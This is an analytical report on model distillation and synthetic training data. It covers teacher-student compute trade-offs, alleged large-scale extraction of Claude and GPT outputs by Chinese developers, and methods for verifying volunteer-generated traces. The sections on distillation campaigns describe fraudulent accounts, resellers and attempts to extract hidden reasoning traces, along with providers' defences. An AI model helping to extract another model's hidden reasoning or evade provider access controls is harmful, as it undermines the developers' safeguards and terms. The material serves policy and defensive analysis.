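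Behemoth already computed those probabilities while training on the same text, so Meta could reuse them to train Maverick on most of the data. Meta had to run Behemoth separately only on text it had added for the student. It calls this method codistillation. The data mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens, and if both models trained on 30 trillion, separate passes through Behemoth would have taken 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over five times as much compute as training Maverick.

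This was a large investment in a teacher, but Behemoth supplied probabilities for existing text, whereas the bootstrapping loop needs a model to solve new problems. Meta announced Behemoth as a preview of an unfinished model, and Lockwood's *Llama 4* attributes its cancellation to poor performance, so Meta's decision not to release it doesn't show that it was worth more as a teacher.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), a disclosure that the European Union's AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models, lists GPT-5, the o-series reasoning models and the GPT-4 family among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-5.2. Models in the same series as o1 therefore helped train a later model, as one would expect from the bootstrapping argument. OpenAI also states that GPT-5.2 is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so any inherited ability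 more likely came from training data than from copied weights.

However, OpenAI does not say how much of the text, which totals more than 10 trillion tokens, is synthetic. Customers could use the teachers it names, GPT-5 and the o-series models, while OpenAI was training on their output. The company also used unreleased internal models, which it describes as specialised for tasks such as producing examples in languages or formats where other data is scarce. One of them could still be a powerful general model.

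According to the same document, OpenAI may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, subject to users' settings and opt-outs. This weakens one reason for keeping a model private, because selling access can bring in new problems and feedback to train on that a private teacher model would not get.

There is less public evidence about GPT-5 itself. *Inside GPT-5*, Forward Future's interview with OpenAI's Mark Chen, includes a segment on how synthetic data "powered GPT-5". This is evidence that GPT-5 was trained partly on synthetic data, but it gives little indication of how much was used or which models served as teachers.

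Other disclosures add little. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it synthetic. The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, notes in its evaluation, *Claude Opus 5*, that Anthropic does not list the models that generated the synthetic data. The group's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises developers more widely for vague language about synthetic data, although the official template has specific fields for it.

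### Smaller siblings and Claude 3.5 Opus

Developers also use large models to improve the smaller ones they sell alongside them. Google's Gemma 3 report, quoted by Hugging Face, describes post-training with a large instruction-tuned teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled versions of their larger siblings, and estimates from their speed that they may have several times fewer parameters. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models often do worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

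These models support the commercial side of the argument, because a company can sell much of a large model's quality at a lower running cost. But OpenAI also sold the larger GPT-5, and many of the teachers developers used in 2026 were specialist models no larger than their students.

A report about Anthropic fits the whole theory most closely but is also the weakest evidence for it. In *Scaling Laws*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model performed well. They reported that instead of releasing it, Anthropic used it to write synthetic data and judge answers while training an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet got better while its running costs barely changed, so selling the more expensive Opus would have made little economic sense.

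Patel and colleagues do not name a source for this account. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He said the training took place nine to twelve months earlier. That timing fits the original Sonnet better than the October 2024 update that their report was about, so his denial may not cover the update.

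Even if the report is right, it describes one decision about one model. Anthropic later sold Opus models again. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a list of models and their training summaries, includes versions from Opus 4.1 to Opus 5.5.

### Why the best model may not be the best teacher

The theory assumes that a stronger model makes a better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, tested this by training students on teachers' probabilities and fitting a formula to the students' loss, their average error in predicting real text. The formula is

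L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ,

where L_S and L_T are the losses of the student and teacher, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The second half of the formula measures how far the student falls short of copying the teacher. More parameters or more tokens shrink that shortfall.

The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could learn by itself:

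g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T ÷ (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁).

Here L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by training normally on the same number of tokens, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are more fitted constants. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises, because a better teacher is harder to copy. The student benefits until the growing difficulty of copying outweighs the better example, and then it gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

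The teacher's size does not appear in the formula. A large teacher with little training and a small one with a lot produce equally good students if the two teachers have the same loss. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

Busbridge and colleagues explain the capacity gap with a simplified mathematical model. As a small example, suppose a task has 16 independent parts, each with a correct value of 1. A teacher can give the parts any values whose squares add up to at most 4. The student can represent only the first four parts. The error is the square root of the summed squared differences from the correct values.

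| | Teacher's values | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow teacher | 1 for four parts, 0 for twelve | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Broad teacher | 0.5 for all sixteen | 2.00 | 3.61 |

The broad teacher is much better overall, but it spreads its limited capacity over parts that the student can't learn. The student copies only the four weakened values, so it ends up worse than a student of the narrow teacher. Real language models are far more complicated, but the same researchers also found the effect in small neural networks, both when they enlarged the teacher and when they trained it on more data.

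A developer can therefore end up with a weaker student by using its strongest model to teach a much smaller one directly. One remedy in earlier work is to distil through models of intermediate size. OpenThoughts also found that the strongest model was not the best teacher, but its two leading teachers had similar numbers of active parameters, so the cause may have been different.

### When distilling beats ordinary training

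Even when a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain compute budget. The student's size limits what it can represent however it is trained, and a teacher can speed up learning but doesn't raise that limit. Distillation stays useful at larger budgets for larger students because they take longer to reach their limits.

A student sometimes beats its teacher, but the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues give no reason to expect repeated imitation to keep lowering the loss. The bootstrapping argument depends on a search and a check that together find better solutions than the model usually writes, and the experiments did not include this process. They also used an English web dataset that is poorly suited to measuring reasoning. The researchers expect their broad findings to apply to training on sampled text, but call for a controlled test.

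Their results suggest that a teacher that will process a lot of text should be relatively small and trained for unusually long, because every extra parameter adds to the compute for each token it scores. If the developer will save the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for many students, the best choice is the ordinary compute-optimal balance between model size and training data. Neither case favours simply using the largest model available.

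Running the teacher can still take a large share of the compute. For students of about 10 billion parameters or more and total budgets above about 10²⁵ FLOP, the best plan divides compute roughly equally among training the teacher, running it and training the student. For small students at that budget, running the teacher and training the student each take about half, and training the teacher takes much less.

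### One, three and ten students

The cost of distillation also depends on how many students share a teacher. If N_T and D_T are the teacher's active parameters and training tokens, the total for one student is approximately

6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T.

The three terms are the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. With a student the size of Maverick and a teacher the size of Behemoth, and assuming 30 trillion training tokens for each, they are 3.1 × 10²⁴, 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows each student's share of the compute, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, if every student is the size of Maverick and trains on the same text.

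| | One student | Three students | Ten students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no teacher | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Existing teacher, run once for all students | 20.3 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| New teacher, probabilities kept from its own training | 54.9 | 20.3 | 8.2 |
| New teacher, run again for each student | 72.2 | 37.6 | 25.5 |

Building a teacher for a single student raises the compute per student to about 18 times that of ordinary training, even if the developer reuses the probabilities from the teacher's training run. With ten students, the multiple falls to 2.7. To be worthwhile, distillation would then have to help each student more than training it on 2.7 times as many tokens would. If the teacher already exists, the multiple for ten students is 1.6.

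Saving the teacher's probabilities is difficult at this scale. With a vocabulary the size of Qwen's and two bytes per number, full distributions for 30 trillion tokens would fill about nine million terabytes. A developer would have to save only the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position or, like Meta, train the student alongside the teacher.

Reasoning traces take far less compute to make because a dataset can be so much smaller. Behemoth could write 4.3 billion tokens, the size of DeepSeek's dataset, with 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a seven-thousandth of what it would take to score 30 trillion tokens. Nearly all the cost is then in training the teacher, and the developer can spread that cost over paying customers as well as student models. This gives companies a reason to sell access to their teachers, unless serving them would take machines away from more valuable work.

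### Data generation in developers' compute budgets

If developers used their strongest models mainly to produce training data, that work should take up a large part of their compute. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers whose combined compute spending in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's, also spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. So the compute used to train a released model is only a small part of the compute its developer needed to make it.

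These estimates are consistent with a lot of data generation, but they don't show how much there is. A company might count sampling as final training if it produces data for a released model, as an experiment if it tests a new recipe, and as inference if it runs on spare serving machines. The company could also count an unreleased teacher's whole training run as an experiment. High spending on experiments therefore fits the theory, but it fits equally well with companies trying many designs and discarding most of them.

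The same problem affects estimates for individual models. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote data for it. The question could apply to OpenAI, whose summary for GPT-5.2 lists the "GPT-4 family" as a source of synthetic data without specifying whether that includes GPT-4.5.

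At two operations per parameter for each token, Behemoth would have to generate roughly 90 trillion tokens to use as many operations as its own training. Far fewer tokens would use as many GPU hours. If sampling ran at 3.6% of the chips' peak speed, as DeepSeek's may have done, and training ran at 40%, then generating about 8 trillion tokens would take as many GPU hours as training Behemoth. DatologyAI generated about that much synthetic text for Trinity Large, though probably with a much smaller model. It would take thousands of datasets the size of DeepSeek's to reach 8 trillion tokens, so a laboratory could make many of them before they became a noticeable part of its budget.

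### What would settle the question

The most useful evidence would be a developer's count of the tokens each of its largest models generated for users, for experiments and for its successors' training data. The central claim would be right if the strongest model generated more tokens for training data than for either other use, and wrong if most of its tokens went to paying users, however useful its solutions had been in training. The European summaries come close to this, since they already cover which models generated synthetic data, but they would also need to cover how much each model generated.

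A developer could test whether the saved solutions matter by training two successors from the same base model with the same total compute. The first would learn from the previous model's solutions and then continue with reinforcement learning, while the second would use reinforcement learning alone. If the first stayed ahead, especially on problems the previous model could not solve, that would support the bootstrapping argument. If the second caught up, the saved solutions would have provided only a head start. DeepSeek's and Mistral's comparisons at around 30 billion parameters gave conflicting results, and both used a teacher larger than the student, so neither tested whether a model can bootstrap a successor of its own size.

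Testing the claim that companies hold back their best models requires a record of when they finished training each model and what they used it for, as well as when they released it. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the European market in December 2025 and published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) the following September, with several other models in between. Customers therefore get at least some of the intermediate models, but any of these could have learned from a larger model that OpenAI never released.

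## Chinese developers training on the outputs of American models

A developer without a strong teacher model of its own can use another company's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive its answers. The seller's machines generate the text, which the customer can save and use to train its own model. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a very large scale, and analysts disagree about how much it has helped them.

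Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the terms of service for American models have long barred customers from training competing models on the outputs. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there have to use resellers or false accounts.

### Documents and accusations

Chinese developers' training on the outputs of American models is well documented, partly by people who did it. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reported fine-tuning a model on tens of thousands of samples from OpenAI's o1 and getting strong results in complex mathematics. They described the practice as widespread but often undisclosed. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents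 for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output.

The accusations against particular companies rest mostly on evidence that only the accusers hold. They go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to the law and policy site Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

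Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed counts. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It also says that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

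In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Most of the totals in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) were much higher.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
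|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | |

The September figure for Alibaba is five times the June figure, although the periods overlap. Either the traffic grew steeply during the summer or Anthropic later attributed more of it to Alibaba.

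Anthropic can count requests on its own servers, but outsiders can't inspect those records. They have to trust its account of who sent the requests and what happened to the answers, including its claim that Alibaba used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports the US restrictions on selling them chips.

OpenAI's accusation is smaller and less well supported. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, and 15,000 suspicious users by the time OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Johnson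 notes that the company published no technical evidence for this and declined to say more, citing security.

On September 8, three US security agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Reuters reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article on Anthropic's June letter in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Alibaba had not answered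 a request for comment when the article was published. Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate and common method, but it objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission.

### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens by February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data was about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable. The estimated amount could therefore meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax obtained perhaps 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange.

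Even that length may be too high. Anthropic says the two companies mainly wanted examples of coding and tool use. A coding agent sends a new request after each step, and many of the responses are short. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the February total would be 16 billion tokens.

Exchange counts also include work other than writing solutions. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and also had Claude judge answers and write tasks. In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. The counts don't include transcripts that companies bought from resellers, as SenseTime allegedly did.

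Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. If this is true, the companies could use the same answer to serve a customer and train a model, and they got realistic prompts for free. Lambert writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that good prompts are now often the hardest part of a fine-tuning dataset to obtain.

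*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, states that even a third of the February haul would be larger than R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". That is too strong. An equal split would give each company 12 to 31 times the 4.3 billion tokens in R1's dataset, and the real split was very unequal. At Lambert's lengths, MiniMax got 30 to 75 times as many tokens as R1's dataset contains, and Moonshot got 8 to 20 times as many. DeepSeek got 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than it had generated for R1.

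### What the sampling itself would have cost

DeepSeek needed 5,000 H800 GPU hours to make the data for R1. At that rate, a Chinese developer could have generated 150 to 400 billion tokens with its own model in 174,000 to 465,000 GPU hours, which would cost $350,000 to $930,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. This GPU time is 8% to 20% of the estimated total for pretraining V3-Base, a noticeable amount of compute but well within a large company's means.

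Buying the same text at an assumed API price of $25 per million tokens would have cost $4 million to $10 million, or about ten times as much. The real price may have been lower, because Anthropic says the resellers often used stolen payment cards. But a developer that paid close to the full price must have either wanted Claude's text because it was better than its own model's or had no spare chips to generate its own.

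The September figures make the second reason more plausible. At Lambert's response lengths, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Generating them at DeepSeek's rate would take 1.8 to 4.4 million GPU hours, or 800 to 2,000 H800s running continuously from May to July. If the responses were a tenth as long, 80 to 200 H800s would be enough.

Lambert thinks scarce chips are a large part of the attraction. A company may have more research money than it can spend on GPUs, and an API lets it spend the rest on inference. Getting access to a forbidden API is much easier than smuggling in and setting up tens of thousands of GPUs. The company also pays only for what it uses, whereas a research cluster requires a large upfront commitment. American researchers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Olmo 3's team used donated cloud credits and millions of GPU hours on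 a national supercomputer to generate synthetic data, because it could not have afforded the equivalent hardware.

### Epoch AI's guess

Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether distillation could let a developer compete with a rival that has ten times as much compute. It guessed, with low confidence and from four main pieces of evidence, that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold, but by less than ten times.

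| Evidence | Apparent saving | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Qwen students on GPQA Diamond | Several times less pretraining compute | A single benchmark |
| The same students on MATH | Hundreds of times less, or more | A single benchmark, and a narrow skill |
| Olmo 3 against other open models of its size | Six times fewer training tokens | The recipe had other improvements too |
| OpenAI's mini models against their larger siblings | Several times fewer parameters | The sizes are guesses based on speed |

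The two results for the Qwen students differ too much for either to represent general capability. Epoch AI therefore gave more weight to Olmo 3 and the mini models, whose results were consistent across several benchmarks. It treats Olmo's factor of six as an upper limit.

Epoch AI warns that savings in tokens and parameters are hard to convert into savings in compute. By the 6N rule, cutting either by a factor of six cuts training compute by the same factor if the other stays the same. In practice, the two often change together; for example, a smaller model may train on more tokens to make up for its size.

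A fivefold saving would let a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute match what the rival could achieve with half of its compute and no distillation, if the saving applied to everything the developer did. But it applies to training runs, and Epoch AI finds that most of these companies' compute goes to experiments. The rival can also distil from its own models, as Anthropic says leading laboratories routinely do, so the poorer developer's advantage is that someone else paid to build the teacher model.

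Epoch AI adds four caveats of its own:

- Students lose ability as they get smaller, and it would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad skills.
- A distilled model may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere.
- The leading companies can keep their best models private or sell them only to selected customers.
- Reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which the poorer developer still has to do itself.

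The third caveat has some support. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which the public can't use.

### The argument that the effect is large

CNAS argues that distillation helps at every stage of training. A developer can use an American model to write synthetic data, supply reasoning traces, clean datasets and grade attempts in reinforcement learning. These gains compound because a student model that has learned from good traces solves more problems when reinforcement learning begins, which gives it more successes to learn from. Its improved traces can then go into the next model's pretraining data, and other Chinese developers can distil from that model. The sampling runs on American machines, which frees the developer's own chips for other work.

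The main evidence for a large effect is indirect. CNAS reasons that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation unless it was worthwhile. Their effort shows that they expect a worthwhile benefit, but not that the benefit is large. If the February text cost a few million dollars, even a modest improvement in a flagship model would have justified buying it.

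CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation is common. Both remarks support the claim that distillation is widespread, but neither includes an estimate of the gain. Another argument is that American developers buy reasoning data and training tasks from specialised suppliers, but the equivalent Chinese industry is underdeveloped, so Chinese developers may be getting this material from American models.

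CNAS concedes that no one can directly measure the effect of distillation from outside. A proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Analysts don't have the model, its training data or the distilled text, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark results are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because science and coding are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies chose to work on useful skills first.

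People with inside knowledge also disagree. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

### The argument that traces are only a start

Lambert and Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, think distillation mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Both have relevant experience, since Lambert helped build a model that learned from other models' traces and Millidge writes that Zyphra also prefers distilling to paying people for data.

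They argue that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own current attempts, which another company's model can't supply. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so a developer that distils still needs its own machines for the largest part of the sampling. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, copied traces contribute a smaller share of a model's final ability.

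An outside model can still grade the attempts, as CNAS says. Lambert replies that grading by another model is unreliable and the strongest models are too expensive to use for it. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in February also looked far too few, since R1-Zero's training run contained about 5.3 million answers and that many exchanges could have graded under 3% of them once. The 12.1 million exchanges alleged for July would have been enough to grade them all. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those involved grading, but the later figure weakens this part of Lambert's reply.

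Millidge argues that a developer could manage without a teacher model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any traces, and a developer that needs some to start with can sample answers from its own model and train on the correct ones, which works but takes more compute. Millidge thinks the harder problems in reinforcement learning are making varied training tasks that a model can't cheat on and dealing with unreliable verifiers and outdated samples. Buying traces solves none of these. Developers in the West pay experts to write out solutions, and Chinese companies could do the same in China. They distil because it is cheaper and easier to organise.

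Mistral's experiment offers some support for this view. Its small model scored only about three and a half points higher with distillation before reinforcement learning than with reinforcement learning alone. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, fine-tuning on traces before reinforcement learning lowered the final model's score by more than four points. Both studies had far smaller budgets than a frontier developer's, but they suggest that scores from before reinforcement learning, like those of DeepSeek's student models, overstate how much traces add to a finished model.

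Traces are probably more useful in fields where a model almost never succeeds, since reinforcement learning can't begin without some correct attempts. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese developer could collect some physics problems, have a frontier model solve them and use the solutions for a first round of fine-tuning. It would still have to sample and filter more data and run a long stage of reinforcement learning to perform nearly as well as models like Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Lambert thinks those two models came out too soon after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to have learned much from it.

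Lambert also doubts that developers need the very best teacher, since smaller ones often worked better for the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo 3.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the reduction lasts, it may provide a test of CNAS's and Millidge's arguments. Chinese developers should fall further behind if CNAS is right, and little should change if Millidge is right. The result may be hard to interpret, because the United States has been tightening its chip restrictions at the same time.

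### Exact traces and summaries

American companies usually show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly to make distillation harder. OpenAI tested whether this works and published the result in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), the company fine-tuned student models on coding and defensive security tasks, using either exact traces or high-level summaries, and then applied a small amount of reinforcement learning. The students trained on exact traces did better.

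This agrees with the OpenThoughts and *Compress-Distill* experiments, in which students learned less from shortened traces. A summary gives the conclusions but leaves out most of the searching and checking that a student needs to imitate.

More reinforcement learning may reduce the advantage of training on a model's full hidden traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found that after this further training, approximate traces can improve a student as much as the full ones. This fits Lambert's view that the starting data matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

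OpenAI also reports that in its own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to read them, because the first signs that an agent is going wrong often appear in its trace.

### American developers and Chinese models

American developers also train on the outputs of Chinese models, mostly in the open. The Allen Institute for AI, NVIDIA and Microsoft have all trained models on text from both Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. The Chinese companies had published these models' weights, so the American developers could run them on machines of their choice without using the Chinese companies' APIs.

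Epoch AI observes that companies with a lot of compute can copy methods from those with less, and that open models make this easier. It therefore doubts that copying methods favours companies with less compute very much. Distillation favours them more, because the developer with less compute usually has more to learn from the other's models.

Chinese developers can also distil from strong open models instead of Claude and GPT. Lambert suggests that open models may even be easier to distil from, since researchers can modify them and study how they behave. Critics could reply that an open model trained on Claude's text only passes the same material along. If Anthropic's account of Qwen's training is right, American developers who use recent Qwen models as teachers may be learning partly from Claude.

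## SYNTHETIC-2 and the H20 chip: generating traces on hardware poorly suited to training

A developer short of training chips can still generate reasoning traces on other processors that run models well. In 2025, volunteers did this with GPUs connected over the internet. That same year, American analysts argued about whether Nvidia should keep selling China the H20, a chip that is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory. How much such hardware can help depends on what sampling requires and how much of a project's time goes to sampling.

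### Traces from volunteers' GPUs

In February 2025, Prime Intellect, a startup that spreads AI work across computers with many different owners, asked the public to lend GPUs for sampling from DeepSeek-R1. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) reports that this produced two million responses to about 1.4 million tasks in mathematics, coding and science. Each contributed server had eight H200 GPUs and enough memory for the whole 671-billion-parameter model. The software cut responses off at 12,000 tokens. Fewer than 5% reached that limit, and most of those were wrong because R1 had started repeating itself.

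Programs checked the mathematics and ran the code, and a language model graded the science answers and software changes against references. About 900,000 responses, or 45%, passed. Prime Intellect fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 of them and reports that the result clearly beat the model trained on OpenThoughts' earlier 114,000 traces, except in Python coding contests. The questions differed too, so dataset size may not explain the whole gain.

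Prime Intellect puts the donated compute at 60,000 exaFLOP (6 × 10²² FLOP). Even if every response had reached the 12,000-token limit, generating them would have taken 2 × 37 billion active parameters × 24 billion tokens = 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3% of the donated compute. The larger figure probably counts what the GPUs could have done at full speed in about 17,000 GPU hours. If so, the volunteers' servers used about as little of their arithmetic capacity as DeepSeek's servers did when generating R1's dataset.

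Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had predicted that R1's release would make the spread of reasoning models inevitable, because anyone could use it to make training data. In *Import AI 399*, Clark (2025) took SYNTHETIC-1 as proof of this.

The next run was larger and used more varied hardware. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs joined over three days and produced four million traces. Of these GPUs, 736 were H100s or H200s in 92 eight-GPU servers, and the rest included many consumer graphics cards.

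Only some of the four million traces were meant for a student to imitate. An updated R1 wrote solutions to the harder tasks. Three smaller models attempted every task that a program could check, and their success rates show which tasks are suitably difficult for reinforcement learning. Mistral graded tasks in a similar way for Magistral. Prime Intellect released all the R1 traces, along with a version that leaves out the incorrect ones, and planned to use the tasks and traces in its next reinforcement learning run. The release doesn't report a model trained on this data.

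### Splitting a model between distant machines

At one byte per parameter, R1's weights fill 671 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. Two such servers can run the model together if each stores part of it. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes the method, called pipeline parallelism:

1. Each machine stores a block of consecutive layers.
2. The first machine runs the newest token through its layers and sends the result, a list of a few thousand numbers, to the next machine.
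3. The last machine draws the next token and sends it back to the first.

The main alternative, tensor parallelism, splits every layer, so the machines must exchange partial results within each layer. This works well in a data centre, where messages take microseconds. A message between continents takes about 100 milliseconds, so a model with 60 layers would need at least six seconds per token. A pipeline of two machines sends two messages per token, which takes 0.2 seconds.

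That still limits a single trace to five tokens a second. By comparison, Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025) calculates that one H100 could in theory generate 121 tokens a second with a 13-billion-parameter model. Generating many traces at once raises the pipeline's total output, because a message about 200 traces takes hardly longer than one about a single trace. With 200 traces, the pipeline's combined limit rises to 1,000 tokens a second.

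Splitting a model over the internet still wastes most of the machines' capacity. Suppose a machine that could hold the whole model takes 20 milliseconds per step. Two linked machines can hold twice as many traces, but each step takes 220 milliseconds, so they generate 18% as many tokens as the single machine would in the same time. They match the single machine only if each message between them takes 10 milliseconds or less. Prime Intellect's software therefore groups machines that are near each other.

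The delays also limit what consumer cards can contribute. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so holding R1's weights would take 28 cards, and generating each token would take 28 messages. The consumer cards in SYNTHETIC-2 probably ran the smaller models. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, fits on one card.

### Checking strangers' work

A contributor who earns rewards for traces could run a small, fast model and pass its output off as R1's. Checking the answers wouldn't reliably catch this, because small models get many answers right. Fake results would also distort the difficulty ratings, which depend on failures as much as on successes.

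Prime Intellect's solution, TOPLOC, requires each contributor to send a compact fingerprint of the numbers the model computed internally. A validator runs the finished text through the model the contributor was supposed to use and compares fingerprints. Using a different model, prompt or numerical precision changes the fingerprint, but rounding differences between types of GPU barely affect it. The validator can process the whole text in parallel, so a typical check took about 25 times less compute than generating the text again.

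The validator checks a pipeline's final output first and accepts the whole group's work if that output passes. If it fails, the validator replays the computation stage by stage to find the first faulty machine, and withholds that machine's reward.

A matching fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but the contributor could have taken the text from somewhere else. To rule this out, the software controls the randomness used in sampling. A program can draw a token v by adding a random number g_v to each token's log-probability and picking the highest total:

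next token = the v with the largest log p(v) + g_v.

If the g_v are drawn from a Gumbel distribution, each token v is chosen with probability exactly p(v). A validator that regenerates the same random numbers can then work out which token the model should have output.

In the whole run, 37 results led to penalties. Prime Intellect treats these as false alarms, a rate of 0.000925%. A low false-alarm rate protects honest contributors but doesn't measure how many dishonest results got through. To find that out, Prime Intellect would have to plant dishonest results and count how many the validators caught.

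### Why training needs faster links

A contributor whose server holds the whole model uses the network mainly to download the weights once and upload text. A 5,000-token trace is about 20 kilobytes. If the server disconnects, the project loses a few unfinished traces, and the software gives those tasks to another machine.

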